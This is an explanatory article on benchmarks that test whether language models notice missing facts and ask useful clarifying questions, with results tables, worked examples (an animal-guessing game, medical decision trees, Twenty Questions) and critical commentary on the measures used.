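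In another test, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models reply "not sure". About 42 percent of the planning problems were incomplete, but Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o said "not sure" in only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of cases. Models that were better at noticing that a problem was incomplete were only slightly better at finding the missing fact. The correlation was about 0.1 in logic and planning and just under 0.3 in mathematics.

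### Several missing facts

When a problem lacks several facts, the model must also decide after each reply whether it has enough to answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues extended QuestBench to this case in a test called MT-InfoSeek. The test uses a *minimal sufficient set*, the smallest group of missing facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. The number of facts in the set, k, measures how much is missing. In QuestBench's incomplete problems, k is 1.

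Their example is an animal that can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. If the animal is a shark, the question about gills settles the matter at once. A turtle takes all three questions, because having no gills rules out the shark, laying eggs rules out the dolphin and having no feathers rules out the penguin. So k is 3, the number of facts needed in the worst case. (Huang and colleagues give the penguin as the hard case, but its feathers alone would identify it.)

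Four equally likely animals have an entropy of 2 bits, so two questions that each halved the list would be enough. None of the three traits is sure to halve the list. Laying eggs comes closest, but some sharks lay eggs and others don't. So k depends on which facts the model can ask about as well as on the number of candidates.

MT-InfoSeek repeats a problem once for every answer that the opening facts allow, to keep models from scoring well by guessing. The animal problem becomes four games with the same opening facts and a different hidden animal in each. A model that always guesses the most likely animal wins one of the four.

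The test has 5,251 problems, which produce 9,006 games, or *task instances*, in five domains.

| Domain | What the model has to find | Problems | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Whether Alice has a certain property | 600 | 1,200 |
| Mathematics | A number determined by a set of equations | 3,480 | 3,480 |
| Biology | The state in which a network of genes settles | 800 | 2,326 |
| Medicine | The recommendation at the end of a diagnostic decision tree | 370 | 1,595 |
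| General knowledge | The hidden item in Twenty Questions | 1 | 405 |

Each mathematics problem has only one hidden value, but that value is a number, which is hard to guess. In the logic problems, guessing can succeed half the time because the only possible answers are true and false.

Huang and colleagues therefore report a second measure in logic, mathematics and biology. *Final sufficiency* records whether the facts a model collected leave only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gave. In these domains, a program replies to the model's questions. In the main logic and biology runs, it gives the least helpful reply consistent with the hidden answer, so a lucky reply can't end the game early.

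### Underestimating how much is missing

Before any conversation, the researchers gave models the logic problems and asked how many facts were missing, from none to four. The models called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6 percent of the time, but they were poor at counting the missing facts. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94 percent of problems with one missing fact, 50 percent with two and 26 percent with three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, although two of the possible answers were too low and two were too high.

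Part of this may come from a misunderstanding, because the instructions ask for the minimum number of facts that would allow a definite answer. A model could take that to mean the number needed in the best case, where a single lucky reply is enough, as it is for the shark. The finding that models notice gaps also needs a control, because every problem in this test was incomplete. A model that called every problem incomplete would have made no mistakes on that point.

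Other work suggests that a model's behaviour can be a poor guide to what it recognises. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could often tell that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but seldom showed this when asked only to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), the spread of models' answers over repeated attempts tracked how much information was missing, but their stated confidence did not. A program could use that spread to estimate how much a model still needs to learn, without relying on the model's own count.

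Choosing the missing facts was harder than counting them. Models could name up to four facts at once, and Huang and colleagues checked whether their choices exactly matched the minimal sufficient set. No model succeeded more than 40 percent of the time with two facts missing, or more than 20 percent with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only modestly. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 22 to 35 percent with two missing facts, but GPT-5 went from 18 to 17 percent with three.

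Most of the logic problems have several minimal sufficient sets, nearly nine on average when two facts are missing. The researchers ruled out the alternatives so that only one set remained. To see whether the choice of set affected the conversations described next, they picked different sets for the three-fact problems and reran four models. Most of the changes were no larger than those between two runs of the same test.

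### Stopping too early and asking too much

A model can ask for one missing fact, read the reply and then decide what else it needs, instead of naming the whole set in advance. The table shows the results when models did this in logic. The first three columns give final sufficiency with one, two and three missing facts, and the other columns describe the games with three missing facts.

| Model | One missing | Two missing | Three missing | Right answers | Questions | Kept asking after it had enough |
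|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.5% | 79.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 4.4 | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% |

GPT-5 rarely picked out the exact set of three facts beforehand, but it almost always gathered enough facts by asking, partly because it asked more questions than necessary. The two Gemini models answered before they had enough facts to determine the answer in about 60 percent of these games.

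The accuracy column hides much of this. Suppose a model always answers correctly when it has enough facts and otherwise guesses between true and false. If it has enough in a share s of its games, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s) / 2

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gives 38 + 31, or 69 percent, and its actual accuracy was 69.8 percent. For Qwen3-30B, it gives 64 percent, and the actual accuracy was 62 percent. Guessing therefore seems to account for most of the right answers these models gave without enough facts. It also halves the differences between models. GPT-5 leads Qwen3-30B by 68 points in final sufficiency but by only 36 in accuracy.

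Requiring a model to ask more questions can partly correct its tendency to stop too early. In one experiment, the researchers rejected any answer a model gave to a three-fact problem before it had asked three questions, but let it choose the questions. The share of games that Qwen3-30B ended with enough facts rose from 27.5 to 53.2 percent, and the share for the smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 56.0 to 65.7 percent. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did not improve significantly, since they seldom stopped so soon. The models could also infer from a rejection that they lacked information, which may be why the Qwen models asked more questions than the rule required. Qwen3-30B still ended nearly half its games without enough facts, so it also chose poor questions.

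The ordinary logic instructions state that the opening facts are insufficient and that the model should not guess. Without this reminder, Qwen3-4B's final sufficiency fell by 14 points, while the changes for three other models were within the noise. In biology, removing a similar reminder lowered the three smaller models' scores by 5 to 14 points. The published results may therefore overstate how often weaker models would gather enough facts for a user who doesn't know that anything is missing.

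A model that asks enough questions in one domain may not do so in another. In the gene tasks, the model must use a set of on/off rules to work out how a network will settle, and it asks about the starting state of individual genes. When the task was to predict one gene's final state and four facts were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information in 90.5 percent of games and GPT-5 in only 51.5 percent, although GPT-5 had done better in the logic tasks. But models generally gathered enough information less often as more facts went missing. In the gene tasks, this was also true when the program gave random or helpful replies instead of the least helpful ones.

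Deciding when to stop is simpler here than in Battleship, where the captain had to choose between asking another question and taking a shot. MT-InfoSeek allows up to ten questions without penalty, so a model loses nothing by continuing until the rules determine the answer. GPT-5's extra questions would count against it if each were penalized. Some of them may also reflect uncertainty, since a model can have all the facts it needs without having worked out what follows from them.

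### After a wrong first question

When three facts are missing, a model can recover from a bad first question. Huang and colleagues compared games in which the first question asked for a needed fact with games in which the second question was the first to do so. In logic, final sufficiency in the two groups differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models and by no more than 10 for the other two.

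This shows that one wasted question does little harm if the next one is good. The comparison leaves out games in which the second question was also wasted, so it doesn't show whether models usually recover. A wasted question would do more harm if questions were tightly limited.

Persistence mattered more when more facts were missing. With one missing fact, models that asked better questions in the first three turns were more likely to gather enough information (a correlation of 0.60), but this correlation vanished with three missing facts. The correlation between gathering enough information and the number of turns rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. Each correlation is based on only 14 models, so these results indicate a pattern but not its exact strength.

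In their written reasoning before the first question, some models considered several facts they might ask about. When a larger share of these facts belonged to the minimal sufficient set, the model was more likely to gather enough information by the end. An increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with about 70 percent higher odds of success. General remarks that more information was needed had no such association. Apparently, it helps a model to know which fact is missing, not just that something is missing.

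On logic and biology tasks, models also often gathered more of what they needed when they asked one question at a time and read each reply before writing the next, even with the same total number of questions. But on the harder mathematics problems, some smaller models did better when they could request all the missing quantities together. When asked to request them one at a time, they tended to stop asking and guess. Qwen3-30B, for example, asked for an average of only 1.1 quantities when four were missing.

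### The order of questions in a diagnosis

In the medical tasks, each reply determines which question makes sense next. On their project page, Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient with pain in the upper limb. The first question is where the pain is worst. If it is worst in the hand, the next question is whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If they don't, painful clicking when a finger bends suggests trigger finger. The decision tree has different questions for pain in the forearm.

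The researchers took 59 such trees from textbooks and guidelines and hid the last one to four findings on the path to a recommendation. They gave the model the possible recommendations and a list of permitted questions, including irrelevant ones from other trees. The table shows GPT-5-mini's accuracy with three hidden findings and ten irrelevant questions, with the number of games in brackets. The last column shows its accuracy when it had access to all 59 trees.

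| Hidden findings collected | Order | Without the trees | With the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Right | 82.0% (61) | 97.9% (243) |
| All three | Wrong | 61.7% (60) | 93.3% (15) |
| Some | Right | 52.9% (210) | 68.9% (103) |
| Some | Wrong | 25.8% (31) | 80.0% (5) |

Without the trees, GPT-5-mini was 20 points less accurate when it collected all three findings in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues conclude that collecting findings in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when the model gets every finding it needs.

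The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish that order is the cause. Both groups ended with the same kinds of findings, so the replies contained what the model needed either way. A model that knows the right tree will tend both to ask in the right order and to reach the right recommendation. When GPT-5-mini could read the trees, the difference shrank to about 5 points, which suggests that missing medical knowledge explained much of it. For gpt-oss-20B, a difference of 12 points remained. Shuffling the replies in finished conversations and giving them to the same model would isolate the effect of order.

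The trees raised GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy on these cases from 56 to 88 percent. It therefore did poorly without them largely because it lacked information about which findings the guidelines depend on, and in medicine the ability to ask the right questions is hard to separate from knowledge of the subject.

### Equally informative questions, different results

Twenty Questions has no fixed list of facts to ask about, so Huang and colleagues could not define a minimal sufficient set or measure final sufficiency. Instead, they measured each question's information gain. The questioner had 20 turns, the last for a guess. The answerer could also reply that a question was partly true or didn't apply.

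After each game, a program replayed it using a list of candidates that the questioner had never seen. Another model judged whether the true reply to each question would be yes, no or unclear for each candidate. The program then updated the candidates' probabilities. A candidate that contradicted a reply kept about 2 percent of its weight relative to one that fitted, and a candidate for which the question was unclear kept about half.

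Late questions have less uncertainty left to remove, so the researchers divided each question's expected gain by the entropy that remained before it:

normalised gain = EIG / H(C)

A value of 20 percent means the question should remove a fifth of the remaining uncertainty on average. The table gives results for 111 everyday targets (animals, places, foods and objects) and a separate set of 200 things, with GPT-5-mini answering the questions.

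| Questioner | Everyday targets: found | Normalised gain | Things: found | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 17.1% | 15.6% | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 16.7% | 26.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 17.7% | 33.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 20.5% | 42.0% | 22.2% |

Models that asked more informative questions generally found more targets, but there were large exceptions. On the set of things, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B asked almost equally informative questions, yet Qwen3-30B found 53 of the 200 targets and gpt-oss-20B found only 22. By the program's estimate, gpt-oss-20B's questions left slightly less uncertainty at the end of the game, so it made less use of the information it had obtained.

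GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also have nearly identical gains on everyday targets but differ by 12 points in accuracy. That difference amounts to only 13 games and could be due to chance.

Most models reduced their uncertainty, measured as entropy, quickly in the early turns, when questions separated broad categories, and more slowly once similar candidates remained. Some slowing is inevitable because there is less uncertainty left to remove. But the final guesses were often wrong, so the models had not slowed down simply because they had found the answer.

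Four failed games by Qwen3-4B show different mistakes. In one, it reached the right kind of object but couldn't separate the target from similar objects. In another, it kept asking about material and origin after unclear replies and ended up with the wrong object. In the third, it clearly failed to use the replies, which pointed to something like a bear, and returned to candidates they had already ruled out. In the last, it chose poor questions, asking about materials and chemistry when the object's use would have identified it.

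Several strong models did comparatively well even though their questions had no clear yes-or-no answer for many of the remaining candidates. A reply of "partially" is also evidence, because it favours the candidates for which neither yes nor no would be right.

### The same dialogue with a different reader

Two models with the same average information gain may not have received equally useful replies, because an average can hide differences between their questions. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues gave several models the same questions and replies from finished games and had each model name the target. Stronger models named it correctly more often.

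The readers all had identical information, so the differences in their success must come from how each model used the replies, not from the quality of the questions. Zhou and colleagues found the same in AR-Bench's situation puzzles. The reverse experiment keeps the reader fixed and changes the questioner, as *ALFA* did for clinical questions. Running both experiments on the same games would show how much of a model's lead comes from asking better questions and how much from using the answers better.

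"Using the replies" in this test takes several abilities. A model has to combine up to 20 replies without forgetting any, but it also has to know the object and think of it. It may interpret every reply correctly and still fail to name a rarely mentioned tool. Models that score well might also be better at guessing which objects a game is likely to include. Asking each model to guess from an empty dialogue would measure this advantage.

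Models can also struggle to use information that arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models on instructions that a simulated user revealed gradually. They performed much worse and less reliably than when they received the same instructions in one message. Translation was an exception because a model can translate each piece of the text separately. The models did not have to ask for anything, so poor questions did not cause the drop in performance. A model that asks questions always receives its information in pieces, and it may need help combining them, such as the summaries that improved some of the medical interviews.

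### Question costs, answerers and the candidate pool

MT-InfoSeek counts all questions equally, regardless of the effort or risk involved in answering them. On one diagnostic path for pelvic pain, asking how long the pain has lasted counts the same as a laparoscopy, an operation to look inside the abdomen. A model that gathers every fact may therefore get full marks for a plan that no doctor would follow. Every problem in MT-InfoSeek can also be settled with the right facts, whereas some real problems can't be settled no matter what anyone asks.

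In the medical and Twenty Questions tasks, language models also answer the questions, and they make mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked 200 of the medical replies by hand and found that 7 percent were clearly wrong and 5 percent were borderline. In one case, the answering model treated a question about the type of hair loss as one about how long it had lasted.

The reported error rate for GPT-5-mini's replies in Twenty Questions is only 0.1 percent, but it covers only questions to which two other models gave the same definite yes or no. A person who independently labelled 300 questions disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 5 percent of them. At that rate, a typical game of 17 or 18 turns would contain about one disputed reply. Many of the disputes concern borderline cases, such as whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, and there are too few disputes to explain why most games failed. The choice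 of answerer may still affect the scores. GPT-5 found 54 percent of the everyday targets when GPT-5-mini replied and 40 percent when Qwen3-30B did.

The information gains depend on the list of candidates used to calculate them. The list has 405 entries for the everyday targets but only 188 for the 200 things, so some of the hidden things can't have been on it. The questioner has to consider every object it knows, but a question that separates two objects missing from the list scores zero, even if it is the one the questioner needs to ask. A person who didn't know the scores chose the better of two questions in 200 game positions and agreed with the calculated gain in 76.5 percent of them. This agreement supports using the measure to compare models over many games more than it supports using it to judge a single question.

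Final sufficiency avoids the problem of the candidate list, but it requires exact rules for what settles an answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows how hard such rules are to write for more ordinary tasks. Its conversations reveal the requirements of a mathematics problem, a short program or a sentence one at a time, and a rule marks each point as incomplete until the model has everything it needs. Eight people audited the conversations and found that the lists of necessary facts often included requirements that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. A model that answered before receiving them would have appeared to stop too early.
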